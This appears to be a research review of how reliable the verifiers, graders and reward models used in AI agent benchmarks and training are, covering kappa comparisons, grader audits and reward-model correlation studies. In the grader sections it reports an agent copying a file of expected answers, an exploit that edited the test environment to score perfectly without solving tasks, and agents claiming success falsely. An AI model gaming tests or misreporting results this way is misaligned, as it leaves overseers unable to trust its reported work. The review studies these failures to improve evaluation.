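The Universal Verifier also uses a newer model than the original versions of the older judges. To find out how much this matters, Rosset and colleagues gave both older judges GPT-5.2, the model behind the Universal Verifier, and separately ran the Universal Verifier with older models. These are the results for outcome labels on the 140 in-house runs:

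| Model | Verifier | Kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | WebVoyager's judge | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| | Universal Verifier | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| **o4-mini** | WebJudge | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| | Universal Verifier | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| **GPT-5.2** | WebVoyager's judge | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| | WebJudge | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| | Universal Verifier | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

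The stronger model cut the false positive rate of WebVoyager's judge from 0.45 to 0.10 but raised its false negative rate from 0.24 to 0.44. WebJudge became so strict that its kappa fell. With each model, the Universal Verifier had a higher kappa than the older judge, so its design helps on these runs.

The Universal Verifier needed both its design and a strict model to reach a near-zero false positive rate. With GPT-4o, it accepted 36% of failures.

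The model also mattered more on the 106 external runs. Running WebVoyager's judge on GPT-5.2 raised its kappa there from 0.13 to 0.36, about halfway to the Universal Verifier's 0.58. Its balanced accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, compared with about 81% for the Universal Verifier. Rosset and colleagues call the improvement from the stronger model modest, which fits the in-house results but not these. The external labels favor the Universal Verifier because annotators gave them after reading its verdicts.

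Another test kept the rubrics written by GPT-5.2 and changed only the model that applied them. Kappa ranged from 0.54 with GPT-4o to 0.74 with GPT-5.1. GPT-4o did about as well with its own rubrics (0.53) as with GPT-5.2's. If the instructions for writing rubrics stay the same, which model writes the rubric seems to matter much less than which model applies it. GPT-5.1 accepted 12% of failures, however, while GPT-5.2 had a kappa of 0.68 and accepted none, so a developer who mainly wants to keep failures out of training data might still choose GPT-5.2.

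### Tuning a verifier on 140 runs

A human expert developed the Universal Verifier in 32 experiments over three weeks. The expert measured agreement with the human labels on the in-house set after each change, and kappa rose from nearly zero to about 0.7. Better rubrics appear to account for roughly half of the gain. That estimate is based on the order in which the expert made the changes, which is weaker evidence than removing each step from the finished system.

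Rosset and colleagues also had an AI agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, try to do the same work. They deleted about 2,000 lines of prompts but kept the program code, and told the agent to raise kappa without raising the false positive rate. Its kappa leveled off at about 0.55 after roughly a day. The agent had the advantage of starting with design principles that the expert had to work out.

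The agent mostly adjusted wording and thresholds to fix individual cases, while the expert drew general rules from them. For example, the verifier was failing runs over trivial points, such as an unsupported remark that most Coursera courses can be audited for free. The expert noticed this and wrote a rule that separates minor faults from critical ones.

When the agent started from the expert's finished prompts instead, it beat the expert's best result. Its most useful change was to pass the rubric score to the step that decides the outcome. A run that scored at least 95% could then fail only if that step identified a specific critical problem.

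Random variation makes these comparisons uncertain. With identical prompts, kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71, so a change with no effect could appear to raise it by 0.07. The agent rejected one set of changes because kappa had fallen. It then remeasured the unchanged system, found that the earlier high score had been lucky, and accepted the same changes on a second try.

The small number of failures causes a similar problem. The published rates imply that only 34 of the 140 runs were process failures, so each wrong acceptance adds about 3 percentage points to the false positive rate. The agent discarded several changes because of one or two wrong acceptances.

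The expert, the agent and the tests of different models all used the same 140 runs. A developer who tries many changes and keeps those that score best will keep some that scored well by chance and some that help only on those runs. A second AI agent checked that the first did not copy test examples into its prompts, but this check can't prevent the first agent from writing general rules that happen to fit those examples. Even without tuning, a kappa of 0.64 measured on 140 runs has a margin of error of about 0.13.

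The external runs are a partial check, and the Universal Verifier's kappa is lower on them. But they come from the same agent and have a much lower success rate, so the drop can't be attributed to tuning alone. A cleaner test would set aside some in-house runs at the start and use them only once, after the final prompt change.

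## Re-checking the graders that ship with agent benchmarks

The rules and tests that grade agents can be wrong, since people write them, usually with one solution in mind. Several groups have now measured how often the official graders give wrong verdicts. A rule gives the same verdict every time, and an agent's confident closing message doesn't affect it. If rules and tests were also reliable, developers who distrust model judges could use them instead, and there would be little need to benchmark verifiers.

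### Rules for web tasks

Lù and colleagues compared the official grading rules of the five benchmarks in AgentRewardBench with the labels from their experts. The last two columns below are estimates based on the success rate of the whole set.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Official rules** | 83.8% | 55.9% | about 4% | about 76% |
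| **GPT-4o judge** | 69.8% | 83.1% | about 14% | about 85% |

The rules accepted few failures, so a run they accepted was more likely to have succeeded than one the judge accepted. But they rejected 44% of the runs that the experts accepted. As a result, they reported a third fewer successes than the experts did and were worse than the judge at separating successes from failures.

One WebArena task is to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered, "The closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park." The grading rule required an exact match to "Acadia National Park", so it marked the answer wrong. A rule that only searched for the park's name would have accepted the sentence, but it would also accept an answer that listed every park in New England.

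Some of the experts' labels are wrong too, which could make the rules look stricter than they are. The re-check by Rosset and colleagues suggests that about 83 of the 312 labeled successes that ended within the step limit were failures. Even if the rules had correctly rejected all 83, they would have accepted only about 199 of the other 273 labeled successes in the whole set, or 73%.

The rules were also much stricter with some agents than with others. These are the results on WebArena:

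| Agent | Success rate according to experts | Success rate according to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| **GPT-4o** | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| **Qwen2.5-VL** | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| **Llama 3.3** | 22.4% | 18.4% |

GPT-4o scored 9 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL under the experts' grading and 4 points lower under the rules. The percentages are consistent with 78 tasks, which would make Qwen2.5-VL's lead under the rules only three tasks. That is too few to show which agent is better in general, but both methods graded the same runs, so they do disagree about which agent did better on these tasks. Claude's lead over Qwen2.5-VL shrank from 17 tasks under the experts' grading to one under the rules. On WorkArena++, Qwen2.5-VL ranked first of the four agents under the rules but third under the experts' grading.

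Exact matching could produce this pattern if some agents answer in full sentences and others in a few words, though Lù and colleagues do not test that explanation.

### Rules that stop working

A correct grading rule can become wrong without anyone editing it. OSWorld's developers spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing the benchmark in April 2024, but users reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of about ten people spent two months fixing them.

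Some problems arose because websites changed. Shopping sites began to block automated visitors, and speedtest.net removed the export button that one task depended on. Other problems had been there from the start, because the developers had not thought of every valid solution. One task asks the agent to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, and the result should pass whether or not the empty line between them is also double-spaced. Another asks the agent to join two spreadsheet files without saying what to do with the second header row. The developers had marked a third task, changing the background of a code editor, as impossible, but agents found an extension that does it.

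XLANG Lab mostly changed the graders and left the tasks alone, to keep scores as comparable as possible. The new graders ignore dollar signs in currency cells, tolerate small differences in color and accept any of several reference files. An agent could therefore score higher on OSWorld-Verified than on the original without improving. XLANG Lab also found that some users had edited tasks on their own machines to raise their scores, so two results on "OSWorld" from the same month may come from different graders.

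The list of fixes doesn't give an error rate. One faulty check may have rejected hundreds of good runs and another none. Users are also more likely to report a check that wrongly fails their agent than one that wrongly passes it.

### Tests for code

Coding benchmarks have the strongest reputation for objective grading, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 coding tasks that were kept after experts reviewed 1,699. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, covering 138 of the 500 tasks that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

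In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix does not need. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a working fix that uses another name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the task description leaves out. For example, the original fix for one mathematics library solved three problems, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

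OpenAI chose tasks that o3, a strong model, often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 tasks, which puts the share for all 500 at 16% or more. The selection also made the audit unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass, since o3 would have passed them.

Overly strict tests can also change what a benchmark measures. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Such a test can pass an agent that saw the original fix in training and fail an equally capable one that didn't.

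OpenAI therefore recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in February 2026. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Of these, AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 broken, and engineers judged 249 broken. Neither review covered the other tasks, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

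This time the reviewers also found tests that accept incomplete work. Engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI agents did so in only 4.1%. If the engineers are right, an audit that relies mainly on AI agents will miss many lenient tests.

Models often seem able to pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory.

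### Wrong answers made on purpose

Auditors can find lenient graders more directly by submitting work they know is wrong. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this for six benchmarks. They made near-misses by taking each task's reference solution and removing a step, changing a value or damaging an output file. They also submitted a run that did nothing and, for some benchmarks, correct solutions that differed harmlessly from the reference.

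| Benchmark | Official grader | Tasks tested | Defects confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents' Last Exam** (professional work) | a program for each task | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one |
| **τ²-bench** (airline and bank customer service) | mainly a comparison of databases | 146 | 33 accept a near-miss; in 24 more, doing nothing passes the database comparison |
| **DeepSWE** (software) | hand-written tests | 106 | 36 give full marks with one section of the fix missing |
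| **MCP-Atlas** (tool use) | one model judge | 500 | 72 change verdict on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
| **Terminal-Bench 4.0** | tests on the final files | 33 | 6 accept a defective result |
| **TB-Science** (scientific computing) | tests on the final files | 39 | 3 accept a defective result |

The last two rows count only usable tasks. Zhang and colleagues list 66 and 70 tasks for these benchmarks but had to exclude the rest, mostly because the reference solution did not pass in their setup. The defect rate on Terminal-Bench is therefore closer to 18% than to 9%.

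On the 33 τ²-bench tasks where a near-miss is possible, the grader caught only about half of the near-misses, so an agent that skipped one required step would often have passed. In the other 24 tasks, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, which is correct when, for example, a customer asks for something the airline doesn't allow. Comparing databases can't distinguish an agent that handled the request properly from one that never replied. In 23 of these tasks, the grader checks nothing else, so an empty run gets full marks.

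One grader in Agents' Last Exam checks processed sales data by comparing five totals, but it never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks even when every transaction belongs to "unknown customer". Another searches a statistics script for five text patterns and accepts it even when random numbers replace the patients' survival times. Graders also reject valid work. For example, one gives zero for standard commands to a computing cluster.

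Zhang and colleagues conclude that official graders are more often too lenient than too strict, the opposite of what Lù and colleagues found. Much of the difference comes from their methods. Removing parts of a correct solution produces many wrong answers and very few unusual correct ones. On τ²-bench, the harmless variations were changes like an extra database lookup, and every grader accepted them. These variations would not have exposed a rule that rejects "The closest national park is Acadia National Park." To find that kind of mistake, auditors need the varied answers that real agents give. The audit of Agents' Last Exam is a fairer test because an AI auditor read each grader's code and looked for mistakes in both directions. Of the 158 suspected defects that remained after a second review, 91 made the grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict.

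Some weaknesses lie in how the checks are run rather than in the checks themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which an exploit scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving a task. The official tests ran in an environment the agent could modify, and the grader accepted whatever results they produced.

An agent can also cheat and still produce a perfect result. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a review by the data company Scale AI, describes an agent that had to write two financial risk reports. It opened the file of expected answers and copied them. The copying is visible only in the trajectory, so a grader that checks only the finished reports will pass them.

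### Graders written by AI

Writing a grader for every task is expensive, so developers increasingly ask coding models to do it. Shi and colleagues generated 603 grading programs for office tasks, and each gave full marks to its task's reference answer. They then took 38 of the tasks and changed the most important number in each reference answer, such as the headline figure of a financial memo. None of the 38 programs failed the altered answer, and 25 still gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error but took off only between 0.4% and 10.7%, because the key number was one item among many in a weighted average. Shi and colleagues recommend that graders fail any answer that gets such a fact wrong, however well it scores on other items.

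Shi and colleagues also criticize two official graders in OSWorld 2.0. One task requires an agent to find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files, and its grader scores the whole job as 1 or 0. A leading model got 0 and two weaker models got 1. They call this a ranking inversion, but it isn't evidence of a grading error by itself, because the stronger model may have made a mistake on that task. Their other example is more convincing. An agent that schedules a meeting at slightly the wrong time gets zero, the same as an agent that does nothing.

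*Veritas* is mainly a system for generating graders, and its results differ from Scale's. It gives a coding model an exact description of the evidence the grader will receive, rules for fields such as banking and law, and nine principles for writing checks. Zhang and colleagues compared its graders with those from seven ordinary coding agents using the same underlying model. They measured agreement with official verdicts by kappa, counting a missing verdict as wrong.

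| Benchmark | *Veritas* | Best of the seven coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| **τ²-bench** | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| **SWE-bench Verified** | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| **TB-Science** | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| **Terminal-Bench 4.0** | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The smaller leads could be chance. Two runs of one coding agent on τ²-bench differed by 0.08, more than the lead of *Veritas* there.

On Terminal-Bench, the *Veritas* graders rejected 97% of empty runs but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Scale's generated graders were instead too lenient, probably because they had all passed a check against the reference answer, which removes overly strict graders. *Veritas* writes its graders without seeing a solution, as a developer must for a new task that doesn't have one.

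The official verdicts can be wrong, so Zhang and colleagues used only tasks and answers that had passed their audit. This precaution is sensible but excludes the tasks that are hardest to grade, including 57 of the 146 from τ²-bench. In addition, most of the answers are altered reference solutions, and agents' real attempts may be harder to judge.

### Grading the same runs with a second verifier

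Human labels are expensive, so some researchers check an official grader against another verifier. Rosset and colleagues used their Universal Verifier to re-score runs by Fara-7B and a GPT-5 agent on three web benchmarks. Two of these, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, ship with model judges rather than rule-based graders. The table gives success rates from each benchmark's native verifier and from the Universal Verifier's outcome verdict.

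| Benchmark | Agent | Native verifier | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WebVoyager** | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% |
| | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| **Online-Mind2Web** | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% |
| **WebTailBench** | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% |

GPT-5 leads in every row, but the size of its lead depends on the grader. On WebVoyager, its lead is 16 points with the native judge and 33 with the Universal Verifier.

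It is tempting to read the right-hand column as the truth, and Rosset and colleagues do treat the Universal Verifier as the reference when they calculate the native verifiers' error rates. But on the labeled runs from Online-Mind2Web, the Universal Verifier itself accepted 8% of failures and rejected 31% of successes. The paper gives no corrected success rates, but readers can calculate them by putting these figures into the Rogan-Gladen formula. For GPT-5 on Online-Mind2Web, the result is

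(0.486 − 0.08) / (0.69 − 0.08) = 67%.

That is higher than the native verifier's 62.0%. If the correction is right, the native verifier scored GPT-5 slightly too low, although its score had looked 13 points too high.

The correction may well be wrong, however, because the error rates come from 106 runs by Fara-7B. WebJudge, the native verifier of Online-Mind2Web, shows how badly such rates can transfer. On the same 106 runs it accepted 40% of failures and 88% of successes. Applying those rates to its score for Fara-7B gives

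(0.322 − 0.40) / (0.88 − 0.40) = −16%.

In the labeled sample, WebJudge accepted 40% of failed runs and a larger share of successful ones. At those rates it would accept at least 40% of all runs, but it accepted only 32.2% of the 298 runs by Fara-7B. Its error rates in the sample therefore don't hold for the larger set, even though both come from the same agent and benchmark. The sample may have contained more misleading runs, or WebJudge may have run with different settings.

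For GPT-5, the same WebJudge rates give a corrected success rate of 46%, 21 points below the figure from the Universal Verifier. The choice of human labels also matters. If the Universal Verifier's error rates are based on labels that annotators gave before seeing its verdicts, GPT-5's corrected success rate is roughly 130%, which is impossible. People would have to label a sample of GPT-5's own runs to find out which estimate is closest.

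### What disagreement shows without gold labels

On WebVoyager, the native judge and the Universal Verifier disagreed on 37% of Fara-7B's 594 runs, or about 220. One of them must be wrong on each of these runs, so at least one grader was wrong on 110 or more. In nearly all of the disagreements, the native judge accepted the run and the Universal Verifier rejected it. The Universal Verifier is therefore stricter, but not necessarily more accurate. If both graders are right whenever they agree, Fara-7B's true success rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 75%.

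Sun and colleagues had the same difficulty when they compared model judges with the human-written graders of three benchmarks. They treated 90% agreement as the standard for replacing a grader with a judge. The best judges nearly reached it on the phone tasks of AndroidWorld and came within about 6 percentage points of it on WebArena. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, their verdicts differed from those of the official scripts about a quarter of the time.

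Sun and colleagues attribute the desktop result mainly to judges that accept failed runs, though they acknowledge that the scripts are imperfect. The repairs to OSWorld show that some of its scripts rejected good solutions, which would produce the same disagreements, so it is unknown how much each cause contributed.

For the same reason, 90% agreement with a benchmark's rules can be the wrong target for a judge. In Lù and colleagues' WebArena results, experts accepted about 119 of 310 runs, the rules accepted 81, and both accepted about 64. A judge that always matched the experts would have agreed with the rules on only 77% of those runs, and training it to agree with the rules more often would have made it match the experts less often.

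High agreement between graders can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues report that their programs agreed with their model judge on 99.5% of the items the judge passed. That figure excludes items the judge failed and cannot reveal errors that both missed. The judge had passed several items about charts it could not see, because the software that prepared its input had extracted only text and tables.

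Grading identical work more than once can reveal errors even when the correct verdict is unknown. When Shi and colleagues gave their judge three copies of the same work, it scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, so at least two of the scores were wrong. Likewise, the 72 MCP-Atlas tasks whose verdict changed on identical input each received at least one wrong verdict. A consistent grader can still be useless, for example if it rejects everything.

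Disagreement between graders is most useful for choosing which runs people should label. For Fara-7B on WebVoyager, they could start with the 220 runs on which the graders disagree, where each label shows which grader was wrong. They would also need to label a random sample of the 374 runs on which the graders agree, because the graders may both have accepted an agent's false claim of success.

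## Whether benchmark scores predict results in selection and training

Developers usually consult a verifier benchmark to choose a model for another job, such as selecting among several outputs or training a policy. To test whether benchmark scores predict performance on that job, researchers score several reward models on the benchmark. They then use each one for the same job, with the same policy and prompts, and correlate the benchmark scores with the quality of the resulting outputs. A correlation of 1 means that the scores predict output quality perfectly, and 0 means that they don't predict it at all.

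When a study correlates benchmark scores with training results, each reward model supplies one data point, however many prompts the study uses. Training a separate policy with each reward model takes a lot of compute, so these correlations often rest on fewer than ten points. They also depend on which reward models the study includes. Almost any benchmark can distinguish a broken reward model from a decent one, so including a few broken ones raises the correlation without showing that the benchmark can help a developer choose among decent ones.

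### Why training is a harsher test than selection

In best-of-N selection, the policy stays the same, so the reward model only picks among answers that the policy might have given anyway. In reinforcement learning, the policy becomes more likely to write the kinds of answers that scored well, then writes new ones and changes again. The usual goal is to maximize

average score − λ × KL(policy, starting policy),

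where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy, and λ sets the penalty for moving.

If a reward model gives slightly too much credit for bullet points, users see somewhat more of them in best-of-16 selection. In training, bullet points become more common with every round, and the policy may end up writing answers unlike anything in the benchmark. Researchers call it overoptimization when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

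*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) analyzes the simplest case, in which a score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise are normally distributed with variances Q and Z, each point of score gained through selection raises true quality by Q / (Q + Z) points on average. Q and Z also determine how often the reward model ranks a random pair of answers correctly. At 75% accuracy, half of each point gained is true quality on average, and at 90% accuracy, about nine-tenths is.

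In this simple case, accuracy is all a developer needs to know about a reward model, and true quality never falls, however much the policy is optimized. But when Wen and colleagues increased N in best-of-N selection with real reward models, true quality fell with some and held steady with others of similar accuracy. The errors must therefore be more than random noise. Some kinds of bad answer consistently get high scores, so stronger optimization selects them more often.

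### Two studies from 2024

Wen and colleagues measure the harm from an imperfect reward model as policy regret:

regret = (best − actual) / (best − worst).

Here "actual" is the true quality of the policy trained with the reward model. "Best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest true quality that any policy could reach without moving further from the starting policy than a fixed KL limit. A regret of 0 means that the reward model cost nothing. Nobody can find the best possible policy, so they used a substitute that they could compute:

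(gain from training with the reward model) / (gain from training with the true reward).

If training with the true reward raises quality from 2 to 6, and training with the reward model raises it from 2 to 5, the ratio of the gains is 3/4. A higher ratio means that training with the reward model loses less of the possible gain.

No formula for human preferences exists, so the researchers used reward models as stand-ins for the truth. They trained ten on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed, and let each one serve as the truth for the other nine. They then compared accuracy on RewardBench with the ratio, using a rank correlation, which considers only the order of the models. The correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning method. This design gives 90 pairs, but they all come from ten reward models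 that differ only in their training labels, so they provide much weaker evidence than 90 independent pairs would.

Accuracy predicted best-of-N results best when the test pairs compared middling answers with poor ones. It predicted PPO results best when the pairs compared very good answers with middling ones, probably because a policy in training soon stops writing poor answers. A benchmark that pairs right answers with plainly wrong ones may therefore suit selection better than training. Using the policy itself to write the test answers did not consistently improve the predictions.

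To test PPE with real people, Frick and colleagues had nine reward models each score the same 128,000 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then trained a copy of Llama on each set of preferences. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons among the nine trained models and three unaltered ones. The best trained model had a rating of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama and 1228 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Four of the nine were rated slightly below the original, though within the margin of error.

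Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor of these ratings, with a correlation of about 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them, but Frick and colleagues had picked popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, so those scores covered a narrow range. They also found that a reward model's weaker categories predicted results slightly better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain, which is plausible. However, the difference between 0.77 and 0.80 is too small to be meaningful, because they tested only nine reward models and tried many combinations of metric and category.

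The study is also weak evidence about proximal policy optimization (PPO) because it used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of better and worse answers. The policy therefore never searches for new answers that the reward model overrates.

### RewardBench 2 in selection and in PPO

Malik and colleagues tested both selection and training in 2025. For selection, the open model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven evaluations covering mathematics, code, instruction following, factual recall and general reasoning. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected. The Factuality score was the best single predictor, and the Math score predicted results on mathematics and code well.

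The answers came from a deliberately weak model. Stronger models got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made little difference, and results on one evaluation no longer predicted results on another. The 0.87 correlation applies to a policy that is often wrong. It is also higher because the 113 reward models had a wide range of scores. A developer choosing among good reward models for a strong policy should therefore expect a weaker correlation.

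For training, Malik and colleagues ran PPO on the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models. They averaged the results over nine evaluations, on which the Tulu model scored 54.1 before PPO.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Built on Tulu, with matching training prompts** | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
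| **The same, but deliberately bad** | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| **Built on Tulu, with different training prompts** | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| **Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct** | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Above a fairly low level, higher benchmark scores did not lead to better training results. Among the nine decent reward models that matched the policy, benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points, but training results differed by only 1.2. The best policy overall came from a reward model that scored 55.5 on the benchmark.

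The three reward models built on Llama have the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and the best selection results, but they improved the policy by at most 2.3 points, while the matched reward models improved it by 5.4 to 6.6. Tulu and Llama Instruct both come from the same pretrained Llama model, so a difference in later training seems enough to cause the smaller gains. The same three reward models also have the top scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and the checkable half of PPE, so choosing by those benchmarks would have led to the same bad choice.

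A single correlation would hide differences between reward models and between training and selection. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPO results is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three deliberately bad ones. For best-of-16 selection with the remaining 14, it is about 0.65.

The evidence for the mismatch effect comes from only five reward models. Malik and colleagues also report results from the best checkpoint of each training run, which they chose using the final evaluations. A developer who trains for a fixed time could get worse results, especially if the reward model causes performance to collapse late in training.

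Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a top reward model, starting from the developer's own policy, instead of downloading the finished model. The results support this advice but don't show why the Llama-based reward models failed. These models could evidently rank the starting policy's answers, since they chose well among them. They may have misjudged the new answers that appeared during training, or they may have ranked answers correctly but with scores so close together that the policy learned little. Malik and colleagues do not test either explanation.

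### Accurate rankings with scores too close together

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that close scores can slow training badly. Their central quantity is reward variance, the average of

(score − average score)²

over the answers that the policy gives to a prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on the distances between them and on how often the policy gives each answer.

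Suppose a policy has four possible answers to a question, and two reward models rank them in the same, correct order.

| Answer | How often the policy gives it | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct and clear** | 20% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| **Correct but confusing** | 30% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| **Wrong** | 50% | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| **Gibberish** | almost never | 0 | 0 |
| **Average score** | | 0.38 | 0.894 |
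| **Reward variance** | | 0.0976 | 0.000244 |

Both models are perfectly accurate, and in best-of-N selection they would always make the same choice. In training they differ greatly. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the policy keeps a weight for each answer and gives answers in proportion to the exponential of their weights. One update, with a step size of 1, changes each weight by

probability of the answer × (its score − the average score).

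For the best answer, this is 0.20 × 0.52 = 0.104 with model 1 and 0.20 × 0.026 = 0.0052 with model 2. After one update, the policy gives the best answer 22.9% of the time with model 1 and 20.1% with model 2. The policy would need about 20 times as many updates with model 2 to make the same progress.

Putting the two reward models on a common scale would not help, because both models' scores already range from 0 to about 0.9. Nearly all of model 2's range separates gibberish from real answers, and the policy never writes gibberish. Some training methods, such as GRPO, rescale the scores within each group of sampled answers, which should reduce the problem, but Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory still hold with GRPO.

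Their main theorem gives a minimum training time that grows in proportion to 1 / (reward variance)^(1/3), so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum is ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores one good answer much higher than all the others. The proofs of these extreme cases assume that each answer has its own weight, as in the example, which is not true of real language models.

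Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If the policy in the example often wrote gibberish, training with model 2 would quickly stop this. So no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. In best-of-N selection, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with each of six reward models and used a seventh, ArmoRM, as the measure of true quality. One of the six was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed together, which left it 100% accurate but gave it the lowest reward variance. The other five were 59% to 66% accurate on the policy's own answers. The perfectly accurate reward model improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first two passes over the prompts, an imperfect reward model also worked better than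 the unaltered ArmoRM.

After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is due in large part to the squeezed model, which Razin and colleagues built to separate accuracy from variance. They say the correlation with accuracy will not always be negative.

Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the imperfect reward models, true quality leveled off earlier and sometimes fell. In a separate test with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy. Policies trained with it gained the most by its own scores, but not the most in true quality. A developer therefore needs to know both accuracy and reward variance. Reward variance is easier to measure, because it requires only a sample of the policy's answers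 and their scores, with no human labels.

### Checking reasons and personal preferences

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose in *R-Align* a different check for reward models that explain their verdicts. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly. A reward model correctly prefers the more sympathetic of two replies, but gives that reply's bulleted list as the reason. An accuracy test counts this verdict as correct, but a policy trained on such verdicts might learn to write lists.

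They therefore compute an F-Score, the share of pairs on which the reward model's verdict and reasons are both right. This score is unrelated to the F1 used for classifiers. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair and decided whether the reward model's reasons matched it.

Two of the reward models tested, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences (74.7% and 74.1%). But 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while one trained with RRM-32B received steadily higher rewards as its performance on other tests collapsed.

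Across all of Lai and colleagues' reward models, the correlation between HelpSteer3 results and the quality of the trained policies was 0.37 for ordinary accuracy and 0.95 for the F-Score. They do not say how many reward models they used, but they appear to describe seven. The collapsed policy accounts for most of the difference between the two correlations. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published scores of the six remaining models are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the F-Score.

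The choice of reward models also favored the F-Score, because Lai and colleagues had trained two of the seven to give verdicts with sound reasons, which is what the score measures. Those two produced the best policies. The larger one led to an average of 61.7 on eight evaluations, compared with 59.4 for a reward model trained on verdicts alone, and the smaller pair differed by a similar amount. Checking reasons therefore looks useful for building reward models, but the evidence that the F-Score predicts training results is weaker than the figure of 0.95 suggests.

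*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. Each pair contains two generally accurate and well-written answers, one that meets the user's specific needs and one that avoids them. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to select among 16 answers from a very small policy and to train that policy with PPO. They conclude that their benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of results.

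The rank correlations are only 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for PPO, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the second-best results in both. Ma and colleagues emphasize another measure, NDCG, which gives most weight to the top of a ranking and reaches 0.92 and 0.93. With six reward models, however, any ranking that puts the best model first scores at least 0.90 under their formula, and a random ranking averages 0.70. The high NDCG therefore shows little more than the benchmark's success in identifying the best of the six, which would happen by chance one time in six.

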